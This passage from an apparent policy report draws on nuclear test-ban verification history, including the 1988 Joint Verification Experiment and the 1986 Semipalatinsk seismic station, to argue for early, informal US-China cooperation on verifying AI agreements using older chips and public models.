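Joint research helped in the later years of the test-ban effort. The Moscow Times (2018) credits the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 with leading to the extra verification measures that let the United States ratify the 1974 treaty. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium argues that years of work by scientists from both sides also help states carry out an agreement.

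Joint work can fail, as it did at the 1959 meeting, where Soviet and American scientists argued over which seismographs and readings to count, already knowing which choices favoured their own governments. An AI exercise could avoid some of this if both sides agreed on the equipment, data and scoring rules before anyone saw a result. Daley wants joint testing to begin before treaty positions harden, in short cycles that participants can revise, and thinks it could start as parallel national or unofficial exercises. Daley considers the Group of Scientific Experts an imperfect model because it took two decades and could rely on existing arms-control institutions.

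Official groups are slow even to start. In 2024 the UN General Assembly began forming an expert group on nuclear disarmament verification, which Mayhew and colleagues expect to start work in 2027. By contrast, under the private American-Soviet agreement of 1986, a seismic station was running near Semipalatinsk within six weeks. An unofficial project on AI verification would first need Chinese partners, and according to Cankaya, almost nobody in China works on the subject.

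Some AI research is also too sensitive to share. In a joint study of how to break a protected chip, each side would learn to defeat the other's safeguards. Chinese and American researchers could more safely start by using older chips and publicly available models to test whether inspectors can catch a staged violation.
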